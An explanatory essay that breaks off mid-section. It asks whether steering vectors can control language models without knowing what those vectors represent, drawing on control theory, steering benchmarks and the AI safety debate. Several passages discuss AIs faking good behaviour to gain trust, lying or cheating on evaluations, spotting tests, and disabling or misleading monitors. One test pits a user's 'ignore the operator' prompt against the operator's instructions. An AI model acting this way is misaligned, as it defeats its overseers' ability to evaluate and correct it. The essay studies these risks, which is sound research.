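# Can AI systems be reliably controlled without identifying their internal representations?

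## What it means to control, observe and identify a system

Control theory is the branch of applied mathematics that deals mainly with choosing inputs to make a changing system, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a power grid, behave as someone wants. Researchers began to apply it in earnest to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, in about 2023, according to *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026). Much of this work concerns activation steering, in which an operator (the person or organisation that wants the model to behave in a certain way) adds a vector to the numbers the network computes between prompt and reply. This can make replies less toxic, for example, or more truthful. Often nobody can say with confidence what the vector stands for inside the network.

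Whether such steering can still serve safety depends on what we need to know about a system to control it. Here "control" has its engineering meaning of choosing inputs to get a wanted behaviour, not the wider meaning of keeping humans in charge of AI. Control theory also distinguishes several kinds of knowledge that everyday speech treats as one, and a system with only two changing variables is enough to show the differences.

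### State, input and output

An engineer describes a system with three lists of numbers. The *state*, x, holds the numbers that fix what the system does next, given its inputs. The *input*, u, holds the numbers that a controller may choose, where the controller is the rule or program that does the steering. The *output*, y, holds whatever the operator or the controller actually measures. For a linear system that moves in steps, two equations tie them together:

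x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

The matrix A determines how the current state affects the next one, B determines how the inputs affect the next state, and C determines which parts or combinations of the state the sensors measure.

A system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other. Textbooks on discrete-time systems often call this property reachability. Starting from zero, the state after one step is B·u(0), after two steps it is A·B·u(0) + B·u(1), and so on. The states that can be reached from zero are therefore exactly the linear combinations of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on. If the state has n numbers, the terms after Aⁿ⁻¹B add no new states, so the system is controllable when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that its columns span all n dimensions.

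A system is *observable* if one can work out its state from its inputs and outputs. In *Observability*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese find it more natural to define unobservable states. A state is unobservable if, for every input, a system that starts there gives the same output as one that starts from zero. As with controllability, there is a rank test. The system is observable when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ vertically has rank n. This test does not involve B, and because the controllability test does not involve C, changing the sensors cannot make a system more or less controllable.

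Now take a state of two numbers, with one input and one sensor:

x1(t+1) = 0.5·x1(t) + u(t)

x2(t+1) = 1.2·x2(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x1(t)

Without input, x1 halves at every step and x2 grows by a fifth. The input pushes both by the same amount, and the sensor reads only x1. The system is controllable because the columns B = (1, 1) and AB = (0.5, 1.2) have determinant 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is not zero. It is not observable because the rows C = (1, 0) and CA = (0.5, 0) have determinant zero. *Reachability and Observability* (Frazzoli, 2011) gives a quicker check for observability. A system is unobservable if C sends some eigenvector of A (a direction that A only stretches or shrinks) to zero. The direction (0, 1) is such an eigenvector, since A stretches it by 1.2 and the sensor reads zero along it.

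One input can control both x1 and x2 because they change at different rates on their own. Suppose x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.01. A first input of about −0.0206 takes x1 to −0.0206 and x2 to −0.0086. At the next step x1 halves and x2 grows by a fifth, which would put both at about −0.0103, so a second input of about 0.0103 brings both to zero. Without any input, y stays at exactly 0 forever, while x2 grows to about 14.7 after forty steps.

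Computing those two inputs required knowing beforehand that x2 was 0.01. Choosing inputs in advance, without regard to what the system does, is called *open-loop control*. According to Frazzoli's *Feedback Stabilization* (2011), it depends on perfect knowledge of the model and the starting state, and on having no limits on the inputs. If x2 started at 0.011 instead, the same two inputs would leave a remainder of 0.00144. By step 40, that remainder would have grown to about 1.5, while the sensor would have read zero from the second step on.

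### What feedback needs

*Feedback control* chooses the inputs from measurements taken while the system runs. If sensors measured both numbers, the rule u = 0.357·x1 − 2.057·x2 would bring them to zero within two steps from any start, even if we had guessed the starting state wrongly. Frazzoli gives the general theorem that a linear rule can give the steered system any chosen rates of growth or decay exactly when the system is controllable. But the rule requires the whole state, and the sensor in the example measures only x1.

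No controller can make up for the missing measurement of x2. Two copies of the system that start with the same x1 but different values of x2 produce the same first output, so any controller that receives only y sends both the same input. Their x1 values then stay equal, and their outputs and inputs continue to match at every later step. The gap between their x2 values grows by a fifth at each step, because the identical inputs cancel in the difference, so at most one copy can stay bounded. The argument covers controllers with memory, nonlinear controllers, and controllers that use random numbers, provided that both copies get the same draws.

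The usual remedy for a missing sensor is an observer, a simulation that runs alongside the system and uses the difference between the real and simulated outputs to correct itself. It fails here for the same reason. Once the simulated x1 matches the real one, the outputs no longer differ, so the observer makes no more corrections and any error in the simulated x2 keeps growing by a fifth per step.

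If we replace 1.2 with 0.8, the problem disappears. The system is still controllable (the determinant is now 0.3) and still unobservable, because the sensor has not changed. But a hidden 0.01 now shrinks to about a millionth after forty steps, and a simulation that starts from a wrong guess about x2 converges to the correct value as it runs. A system has this weaker property, called *detectability*, when every part of the state that the outputs do not show decays by itself.

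Moving the sensor has the same effect as reducing the growth. If the factor stays at 1.2 and the sensor measures x2 instead of x1, the system still fails the rank test for observability because x1 does not show in the output. But x1 halves at every step anyway, and the rule u = −1.2·y sends x2 to zero in one step, after which x1 decays to zero. An unstable and unobservable system can therefore be quite easy to stabilise. *Reachability of DT LTI Systems*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, introduces reachability and observability as together the minimal conditions for a stabilising feedback controller. Weaker conditions are enough, since only the parts of the state that do not decay on their own have to respond to the inputs and show in the outputs. Controllability therefore does not require observability, while feedback control from outputs requires detectability.

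Detectability also has limits, which appear when the operator's target is not zero. Suppose the system starts at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the operator wants to hold the output at 1. A constant input of 0.5 keeps it exactly there. With the factor 1.2, x2 passes 12 within ten steps while the sensor reading stays at 1. With the factor 0.8, x2 levels off at 2.5. An operator who has the equations could calculate that value without measuring x2, but whether it is acceptable depends on what x2 is, which a rank test doesn't show.

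Textbooks also describe a "separation principle" for linear systems, under which an engineer can design the state estimator and the controller separately and then combine them. This principle concerns how to organise the design work, which is a different question from whether a system can be controllable without being observable.

### A language model as a controlled system

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer turns the *activations*, a long vector of numbers for each token, into new activations. The model then uses the last layer's activations to assign a probability to every possible next token. This process has no obvious time variable, so researchers who want to write the model as a control system have to choose what counts as time.

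Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, treat each layer as a time step. They track the activations z at the final token and write z(k+1) = φₖ(z(k)) + u(k), where φₖ is the function that layer k computes and u(k) is the vector that the controller adds. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses the same layer-by-layer form. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, treat each token as a time step, as did *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), an early attempt to define controllability for prompts. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat each turn of a dialogue as a time step.

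| Unit of time | State | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer (Skifstad and colleagues) | Activations at the final token | A vector added at each layer | The next token |
| Token (Liu and colleagues) | A sliding window of recent tokens | The newest token | The scores from which the next token comes |
| Dialogue turn (Cheng and colleagues) | The opening prompt, then the model's replies | A user's prompt, or a steering vector | A measurement of the reply, such as its length |

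The answers depend on what we count as the system's state. Liu and colleagues prove that a standard language model is observable when its whole context is visible as text. Even a reader who missed the beginning knows the full state once the context window contains only tokens the reader has seen. The result fails if there is a hidden system prompt (instructions from the provider that the user does not see), because several internal histories then fit the same visible text. The proof also concerns the text and what follows from it. Computing the activations from a known text still requires running the network, which requires the weights. A user who sees only the replies and counts the activations as the state can therefore determine much less about that state than the word "observable" suggests.

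Controllability is just as sensitive. Skifstad and colleagues can add any vector at any layer, so in their equations B is the identity matrix and they can set the activations to any value in a single step. An operator who has one fixed direction per layer chooses only one number per layer. The set of activations this operator can reach has at most as many dimensions as the network has layers, which is usually far fewer than an activation vector has. But few operators want to reach every pattern of activations. They care about what the model writes, so Cheng and colleagues define controllability on outputs. They call a model controllable on a set of output values if, from every opening prompt, some inputs lead to each value in the set. Neither kind of controllability implies the other. Stability also depends on the setting. A network has a finite number of layers, so "dies away by itself"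 has no literal meaning along them, and what matters is how large a disturbance has become by the last layer. Tokens and turns can continue indefinitely, so detectability has its ordinary sense there.

All of these systems are nonlinear, so the matrices A, B and C exist only as approximations around a particular run of the model. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, obtain them for one prompt at a time. They hold the rest of the prompt fixed, slightly change the activations of the last token, and record how the effect carries from layer to layer. This gives each layer its own A, called a Jacobian, which is a matrix describing how small changes in one set of numbers change another. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, uses such Jacobians to compute how easily changes to the input excite each neuron and how strongly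 that neuron then affects the output. These measures turn the yes-or-no properties of the rank tests into matters of degree.

The steering itself is one addition. At a chosen layer the operator replaces the activations h by

h + α·v

where v is the *steering vector* and α is a number that sets the strength. Set this beside A·x + B·u: the vector v does the work of B and the number α does the work of u. The common recipe for v needs two sets of prompts that differ in the respect that matters, for example benign prompts and toxic ones. The operator runs the model on all of them, records the activations at the layer, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. In contrastive activation addition, a variant that *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, the prompts come in pairs with contrasting answers. The other recipe is gradient descent, which adjusts the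 numbers in v little by little until the model, with v added, produces the target sentences. Nosrati and colleagues describe both for steering a model's style. In neither does anyone have to know what v represents.

The effect of adding a given v depends on the activations it is added to and on how the later layers process the result, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* also notes. For small α, the change in an output score is roughly α·C·J·v, where J is the product of the later layers' Jacobians and C is the readout of the score. Nettasinghe and Joseph measured this change in GPT-2-large, a 2019 model, by adding a small multiple of a concept vector before each layer in turn. In some tasks the effect kept rising towards the last layers, and in others it stayed high across a broad band of middle and late layers, so no single layer was best for every task.

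If v and α are fixed before the model runs, activation steering is open-loop control in the sense used above, because nothing the model does changes the push. Nosrati and colleagues class activation steering as feedback because it acts on the state, but that seems too generous. Skifstad and colleagues criticize much of the earlier work for being open-loop. Their own controller reads the activations at each layer and sets the size of the push according to their distance from a target.

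### Three things an operator may lack

People who say that a model must be "identified" before anyone can control it may mean any of three things.

Identifying a system may mean finding its equations. *System identification* is the search for the one set of equations that explains how a system responds to inputs. Liu and colleagues use the term for learning a model's parameters and distinguish it from observability. Observability concerns which internal histories a model's outputs fail to tell apart, a question one can ask only after the model is trained. System identification can succeed on its own terms and still miss what matters. In the two-state system, someone who records only u and y will find that y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + u(t) fits every record without error, even though the equation omits x2.

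An operator with open weights does not need this search, because the weights and the architecture are the equations. Skifstad and colleagues compute their Jacobians directly from them. Cheng and colleagues design their method for models that customers can reach only through an interface, where the equations are unavailable, so they treat the model as opaque. Nettasinghe and Joseph call language models "analytically opaque" even though every update from layer to layer can be computed. They respond by fitting a simpler stand-in, a linear system with a state of 32 numbers, and checking how well it forecasts the effect of a push at each layer on the final score. The average rank correlation between forecast and measurement rose from about 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2 they tried to 0.995 in GPT-2-large. The fit is impressive, but it was made for one prompt at a time and on models far smaller than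 current ones. The stand-in provides the same type of knowledge as the weights, in a form that is easier to use.

Identifying can also mean *representation identification*, the search for the one internal direction or structure that carries a concept, such as toxicity, in a given network. A difference of averages gives a direction that changes toxicity, which is a weaker result because more than one vector may have the same effect. Skifstad and colleagues assume that the directions of different concepts are nearly at right angles. They concede that other concepts leak into their measurement because the angles are imperfect, but report that the approximation is good enough for steering. An operator who only wants to steer therefore doesn't need to identify the representation.

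Or they may mean a human-readable description of what a direction represents. A vector made from benign and toxic prompts might track hostility, swearing, or merely the websites that the toxic examples came from. A vector that tracks any of these could lower a toxicity score in a test, but the three would give different results on a polite threat. Someone can also give a sensible label to a vector that the network uses for something else.

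Engineers usually know what a system's variables represent but not its exact equations. They know that x2 is the temperature of a reactor, but not whether its growth factor is 1.15 or 1.25. Robust control, the design of one controller that works for every system in a stated set, developed around this kind of uncertainty. An operator with an open-weight language model has nearly the opposite problem. They can compute the growth factor to as many digits as the hardware allows, but may not know that x2 is the variable to worry about.

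## The view that controlling behaviour is enough

An operator who steers a model with a vector of unknown meaning has not identified a representation. On one view this is no loss for safety, provided that the vector reliably makes the model behave as the operator wants. The argument has four steps, which different authors supply:

1. Safety is a property of behaviour. What makes a system unsafe is what it writes or does.
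2. Operators can tune an intervention by its effects on behaviour, and can judge it by them too.
3. Feedback corrects errors that nobody predicted.
4. Theories of how networks represent concepts may be false, so a control that does not rest on them is safer.

Nothing in this says that knowledge of a network's internals is useless, only that safety can do without it.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

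A model that computes something sinister but never acts on it harms nobody. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts something close to this. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he asks that an AI's motives lead in practice to safe behaviour on any "dangerous inputs" it actually meets, meaning situations that give it a real option of going rogue, for example by sabotaging its operator or trying to seize power. On this account, motives matter through the behaviour they produce in situations that arise.

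But "behaviour" here can mean what the system does in every situation it will meet in use, or only what it does in the situations where someone has tested it. Safety depends on all of its behaviour in use, and tests show only part of that. Two systems can behave identically in every tested situation and differently in the others, so test results can't distinguish them. The first step is therefore true if it refers to all behaviour in use, but then it does not settle what an operator has to know. Similarly, a bridge is safe if it stays up, which is a fact about its behaviour, but engineers still inspect the steel so that they don't have to find its limit by loading the bridge until it fails.

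### Tuning vectors by their results

Good evidence supports the claim that operators can tune interventions by behaviour. Much of it comes from AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well a method makes a model include a given concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", in its answers. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* to compare ways of finding a steering vector. For each of 500 concepts, they had 72 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same instruction, but only one included the concept. They adjusted the vector by gradient descent until adding it made the answer with the concept more likely than the other, and removing its direction from the activations made the answer without the concept more likely.

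They then tried each vector on ten new instructions, using five to choose the strength α and five to calculate the score. A language model graded every reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained α together with the vector, and added the vector at only four tokens of the prompt rather than at every token of the prompt and reply. The table compares both kinds of trained vector with difference-of-means vectors and with prompting, which asks the model to include the concept.

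| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Trained vector, every token (Wu and colleagues' method) | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens (Bao and colleagues) | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

The difference-of-means recipe has the clearer rationale, since it isolates what distinguishes two sets of texts, but it steers much worse. Gradient descent also needs the right training objective. With an older one, gradient-trained vectors scored only 0.217 on Gemma-2-9B, below the difference of means. Researchers found which objective works by trying different ones and comparing the scores, which is the method recommended in the second step.

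Prompting requires no access to the model's internals, and it often works better than steering vectors. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3-27B, prompting scored 1.547 and their vectors scored 1.269. The vectors did better when users tried to override the operator's instructions. In one test, the operator wanted to stop the model from following 20 simple rules, and the user's prompt told it to ignore the operator. The best prompt-based defence on the same model scored 0.275, and the vector scored 0.734.

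A model can score well on steering and still do much worse at other tasks. Bao and colleagues gave their steered models a short set of school arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97 percent without steering, 93 percent with a prompt asking for the concept, 79 percent with a vector at four prompt tokens, and about 7 percent with a vector at every token. The two kinds of vector had AxBench scores of 1.102 and 0.982 respectively, from which a reader could hardly predict this gap. A behavioural test did expose the problem, as someone who favours such testing can fairly point out, but only because the researchers thought to check arithmetic.

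Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tuned an intervention in the same way for a purpose closer to safety. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the activations. The difference of means between the models' ordinary replies as an assistant and the characters they played fully gave a direction v at each layer, the assistant axis. Models whose activations lie far from the assistant end are more likely to comply with harmful requests. To prevent this, the researchers put a floor τ under the component of the activations h along v:

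h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is that component, if v has length one. Suppose the floor is 5. If the component is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and brings the component up to 5. This method, called activation capping, is a simple form of feedback control.

Lu and colleagues chose the floor by trial and error. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the components they had recorded, over various ranges of layers, and kept the settings that gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful replies and preserving abilities. For Qwen 3 32B, these were the 25th percentile and layers 46 to 53 of 64. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 jailbreak prompts, which ask the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Scores did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following,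 general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

This is a real gain, and the researchers achieved it without a full account of the network. They measured the 60 percent figure on the kind of prompt they had used to choose the settings, but they also checked the settings on a few long conversations, including one with a simulated user in distress. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded in 65 to 88 percent of cases across the three models, so at least a quarter presumably still work with it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also found that floors set on English text do not transfer to other languages.

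Lu and colleagues did start from the hypothesis that the assistant persona is represented by a direction or region in the activations, and they inspected which characters lie at each end of the axis. A supporter of the behavioural view can treat this work as a way to find candidate directions, then use behavioural tests to choose which to keep. It helps the behavioural view that the main axis of variation among the characters, a somewhat different direction, worked equally well for the interventions. Lu and colleagues therefore did not have to establish which of the two was the "real" persona direction.

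*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) lists reduced interpretability and more complicated training among the drawbacks of gradient-based methods. But more interpretable methods may be starting to steer nearly as well. One such method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands, which researchers then try to label. Steering with these features scored 0.191 on Gemma-2-9B in early AxBench results and 0.546 after other researchers selected the features more carefully. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that features selected and labelled by their supervised method come close to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of extra weights. They too used a behavioural score to judge which features were good, but their finding suggests that an operator may be able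 to steer effectively with vectors that someone can explain.

### Errors that nobody predicted

The third step borrows one of the best results in control theory. Take the growing variable from the earlier example and add a disturbance d, such as wind on a car:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + d(t)

The operator knows only that d never exceeds 0.01 in either direction. If x starts at zero and the operator fixes the inputs in advance, disturbances that all point the same way can push x about 73 units off course within forty steps. If a sensor measures x and the controller applies u = −1.2·x, the growth cancels and x(t+1) = d(t). The error then never exceeds 0.01, even if an adversary who knows the rule chooses every disturbance, so the operator does not need to know what the disturbance is or where it comes from. The operator does not need an exact model of the system either. If the true growth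 factor is 1.3, the same rule keeps the error below about 0.0112.

This guarantee is attractive for AI safety, where many of the errors will be ones nobody has listed. But it holds only under certain conditions, and I think two of them matter a great deal here.

The sensor has to measure the right thing. If it reads 0.5 too low, the controller holds x near 0.6 for as long as it runs, because feedback corrects disturbances to the system but not errors in the measurement. For a language model, the sensor might be a toxicity classifier or a human rater. Unlike an engineer who programs a car to reach a known destination, people often don't know exactly what they want from an AI system. They may also be unable to judge work that is beyond them. Carlsmith (2025) warns in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that training on inaccurate evaluations can reward an AI for lying, or for cheating in ways that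 its operator can't detect.

The operator also has to survive the first error. In the equation above, the controller stops disturbances from building up, but each new one still arrives in full at the next step. If a single deviation of 0.01 were catastrophic, feedback would not help. A system that can disable or mislead its own monitor is a worse problem, because the proof assumes that the disturbances are bounded and that the feedback keeps working.

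### Doing without a theory of representation

Much work on steering assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026), a computer scientist at Columbia University, advises against this because he was able to train single vectors that steer for different tasks at different strengths. He argues that researchers should expect a network to process any intervention in complicated ways, and should therefore put their effort into strong evaluations and "what works best for controlling and monitoring models". He also leaves room for bets on what is likely to work best in the future, so his advice is not an argument for abandoning interpretability research.

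The case for the fourth step is that trust based on test results doesn't depend on a theory of what a vector represents. If an operator instead trusts a vector because a theory implies that it represents harmlessness, and the theory is false, that trust has no basis.

This operator must still assume that situations in use resemble the tests. A true theory of the network would support predictions about untested situations, which test results alone do not. Giving up a doubtful theory therefore removes a source of false confidence but gives no new grounds for confidence. Hewitt's experiments also limit what each test shows, because if a vector can steer for another task at another strength, a test at one strength is good evidence only about that strength.

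The argument therefore depends mostly on its second step, especially the claim that operators can judge an intervention by the resulting behaviour. Defining safety as good behaviour does not give operators a way to check it. Feedback needs a measurement that means what the operator thinks it means, and the advice to trust evaluations over theories is only as good as the evaluations. The experiments support the claim well for conditions like those tested. Whether it holds under other conditions is central to an older argument about AI as a whole.

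### Is AI easy to control?

In their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They argue mainly by comparing AI systems with people. Parents and societies shape children from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still turn out reasonably well. Developers have more control over an AI, because they can observe and modify every weight, compute the changes that will produce a wanted behaviour, and determine everything the system sees. They can also try an intervention in many simulated environments and reset the system's memory each time, so that it cannot adapt to the experiment. Pope and Belrose argue that even a secret plan to kill people would not last, because gradient descent would repurpose the circuitry behind it to improve performance.

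Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said he had only skimmed the essay, objected that having the weights is far from understanding what goes on in them. Pope answered that the argument had almost nothing to do with understanding. He said that optimising a system with access to its weights controls it better than optimising it without that access, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works inside. This is the strongest version of the behavioural argument's second step, and it is consistent with the later results on trained vectors as a claim about *producing* behaviour.

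Soares's other objection seems to me the stronger one. Evolution trained squirrels to reproduce, and they do. They have not invented birth control, but that is little evidence about whether they would if they became much more intelligent. Humans, whom evolution shaped in the same way, did invent it. So good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a system will behave once it has new abilities and, for the first time, real options to act against people. Testing it with simulated options may not help either, since Soares expects a capable AI to find ways of telling them from real ones. Pope rejected the comparison because evolution and machine learning differ in too many specific ways to predict one from the other. He may be right, but rejecting the analogy does not show that tests in training predict behaviour in situations that training did not contain.

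*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that an easy technical solution would not prevent disaster if some developers failed to use it. It also objects that Pope and Belrose's essay depends on how current language models work. An AI that keeps changing its own weights as it thinks, as a human brain does, becomes a different system as it reads new things, so earlier experiments on it may no longer hold. People can also keep a desire secret for years without their brains overwriting it. Byrnes finds many of the optimistic claims "pretty plausible" for AI that developers train much like today's language models, and says the same of pessimistic ones. Belrose denied that the arguments need anything like a language model and said they hold wherever developers align a system by optimising with access to its internals. But Byrnes's objection about experiments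 stands, because access to the weights does not make earlier experiments valid for a system that has since changed.

### What a science of behaviour could deliver

Carlsmith's essay estimates more carefully how far behavioural methods can go. It distinguishes behavioural science, which treats an AI as opaque and studies what it does, from transparency tools, which give some access to how it thinks. Carlsmith is optimistic about behavioural science. People already decide whom to trust mostly from behaviour, with no useful lie detector for the brain and little help from neuroscience. They can be confident that a good friend would not commit murder, even if the friend has never had the chance.

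Researchers could in principle study an AI's behaviour much more thoroughly than a human's. Carlsmith uses the term "accessible behavioral profile" for everything an AI does on the inputs that researchers can safely test. When they find something worrying, such as blackmail, they can vary the situation to learn which features of it produce the behaviour. They can repeat the survey quickly after every change in training, with other AI systems doing much of the work. Carlsmith imagines a button that displays a summary of the profile. With this much data, people might come to trust a roughly human-level AI more than a human to refuse a chance at world domination, though that might still not be enough trust.

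Behavioural science cannot test the case that matters most, because nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over to see whether it declines. Evidence from safe inputs has to carry over to dangerous ones on the first attempt, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". This problem gets harder as AIs become more capable, because fewer tests remain safe. For example, even a long conversation with a tester may be dangerous if the AI is persuasive enough.

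Carlsmith's plan has four parts. Developers get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it is not faking, study how it generalises until they are justifiably confident about how it will behave when it meets dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. Behavioural methods can help a great deal with studying generalisation, and with the first part as long as someone can evaluate the AI's work accurately. Mistakes there need not be catastrophic, since an AI that learned to cheat on its tasks would not necessarily try to seize power.

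Behavioural methods are weakest at detecting an AI that behaves well in order to be trusted with more power. Carlsmith considers this the hardest part of the plan and expects it to be difficult with behavioural science alone, because such an AI tries to act just as a safe one would. If it is good enough at this, further tests will only show more good behaviour. So although Carlsmith is confident in behavioural methods, he wants researchers to combine them with tools for examining an AI's internals.

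## The view that reliable control needs a model of the controlled system

Carlsmith wants to examine AIs' internals to catch any that fake good behaviour. Others make the broader claim that reliably controlling any system requires a model of it. If that is right, steering a language model with vectors of unknown meaning is unreliable, however good the test scores. The claim draws on a family of theorems that began in 1970 and on a practical argument about untested situations.

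### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of the theorems comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. "Regulator" is their word for a controller. S is what happens in the rest of the system, such as the positions and fuel levels of aircraft around an airport. R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which R and S determine together. Each value of S has a fixed probability. The regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response for each value of S.

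Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome is as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Suppose that three disturbances are equally likely, that the regulator has three responses, and that the outcomes are a, b and c:

| | Response r1 | Response r2 | Response r3 |
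|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance s1 | a | b | c |
| Disturbance s2 | b | c | a |
| Disturbance s3 | c | a | b |

A regulator that always chooses r1 produces each outcome a third of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. A regulator that responds to s1 with r1, s2 with r3 and s3 with r2 produces outcome a every time, so the entropy is zero. If this second regulator chooses between r1 and r2 with equal probability whenever s1 occurs, outcome b occurs one time in six and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits.

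The proof generalises the coin toss. If a regulator sometimes gets one outcome and sometimes another from the same disturbance, it can lower the entropy by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall. A regulator that minimises the entropy therefore gets a single outcome from each disturbance. Several responses may lead to that outcome, and choosing among them at random doesn't raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby regard the randomness as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator has one response to each disturbance, so R is a function of S. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because this function exists.

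They concluded that their theorem moves model-making "from optional to compulsory", for engineers and for brains. But they concede in their commentary that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complicated. The function also doesn't have to carry any information. If r3 led to a in every row of the table, a regulator that always chose r3 would be optimal and simple, and it would count as a model of the disturbances even though it ignored them. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so a regulator that got c every time would do just as well, even if c were a plane crash.

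These problems don't affect one idea in the paper. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors (feedback) from regulators that respond to the causes of errors, and they consider the first kind inferior because something has to go wrong before it acts. If a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But in a blast of icy air, the cow's skin senses the cold and the cow starts to warm itself before its blood has cooled. Responding to the cause can prevent even the first error, but it requires some knowledge of what the cause will do.

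### A repaired version

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth with pointing out that the 1970 proof does not establish what its title claims. Wentworth objects that modeling a system usually means reconstructing its variables or structure from partial information. Conant and Ashby's regulator has direct access to S, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

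Wentworth repaired the theorem in two stages. In the first, the regulator sees only some data X that bear on S, and it tries to maximise expected utility, so it matters which outcome occurs. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each value of S given X and chosen its response from those probabilities alone. It need not actually calculate them, because it might get the same responses from a lookup table.

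The second stage gives the regulator a memory. It observes X, stores something, and only later receives its task. With the same three disturbances, one stored yes or no is enough if the task is always to report whether s1 occurred, or always to report whether s2 occurred. If the task could be either one, the memory has to distinguish all three disturbances.

Wentworth's general result assumes that the regulator is optimal and stores as little as possible. It also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data give different probabilities for S, at least one task calls for different responses. The memory must then distinguish exactly those sets of data that give different probabilities. Most people would accept that this is a model. The theorem doesn't specify how the regulator encodes it, so someone could know that the memory contains the probabilities without knowing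 how to read them.

### The internal model principle

Control theorists reached a related result, the internal model principle, by another route. Engineers had known since the 1930s that feedback alone could shrink an error only by reacting very strongly to it. Adding a model of whatever generates the disturbance, or the signal to be tracked, made the error exactly zero with moderate reactions, even when the system's parameters were somewhat off. The internal model principle is the converse, that a controller must use feedback and contain such a model if it keeps the error at exactly zero even when the parameters change. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham gave the principle its classic form for linear systems in 1976, and Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, extends it to systems described using only sets and functions.

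The growing variable from the earlier sections shows why, this time with a constant disturbance d of 0.01:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + d

The rule u = −1.2·x cancels the growth but leaves x at 0.01 forever. Now let the controller also keep a running total w of past errors:

w(t+1) = w(t) + x(t)

u(t) = −1.2·x(t) − 0.25·w(t)

Starting from zero, x rises to 0.01, then falls to about 0.0002 by the tenth step and keeps shrinking. The total w settles at 0.04, where −0.25·w equals −0.01 and cancels the disturbance. Engineers call w an integrator, and some controllers for language models now use one. The integrator cancels any constant d, and x still goes to zero if the growth factor is actually 1.3.

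Once x is zero, the equation for w reduces to w(t+1) = w(t). A constant disturbance obeys the same equation, d(t+1) = d(t), so the integrator contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. It needs this copy because the disturbance continues at zero error but the feedback no longer supplies any information, so the controller has to produce the cancelling signal by itself.

The copy has to match the type of disturbance. If the disturbance grows by 0.01 at every step, the same controller leaves x at 0.04. To remove that error, the controller needs a second integrator, and to cancel a steady oscillation, it needs a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

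Wonham's 2018 proof assumes that regulation is perfect, that the controller runs by itself whenever the error is zero, that its states reveal the state of the outside source, and that the whole system settles into a pattern determined by that source. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, objected that this seems to assume the conclusion. The author largely agreed, but added that, according to Wonham, real controllers that work meet these assumptions. Perfect regulation is the hardest assumption to accept. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* considers treating small errors as zero, but doubts that this works for every system, since small errors can build up.

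### What counts as a model

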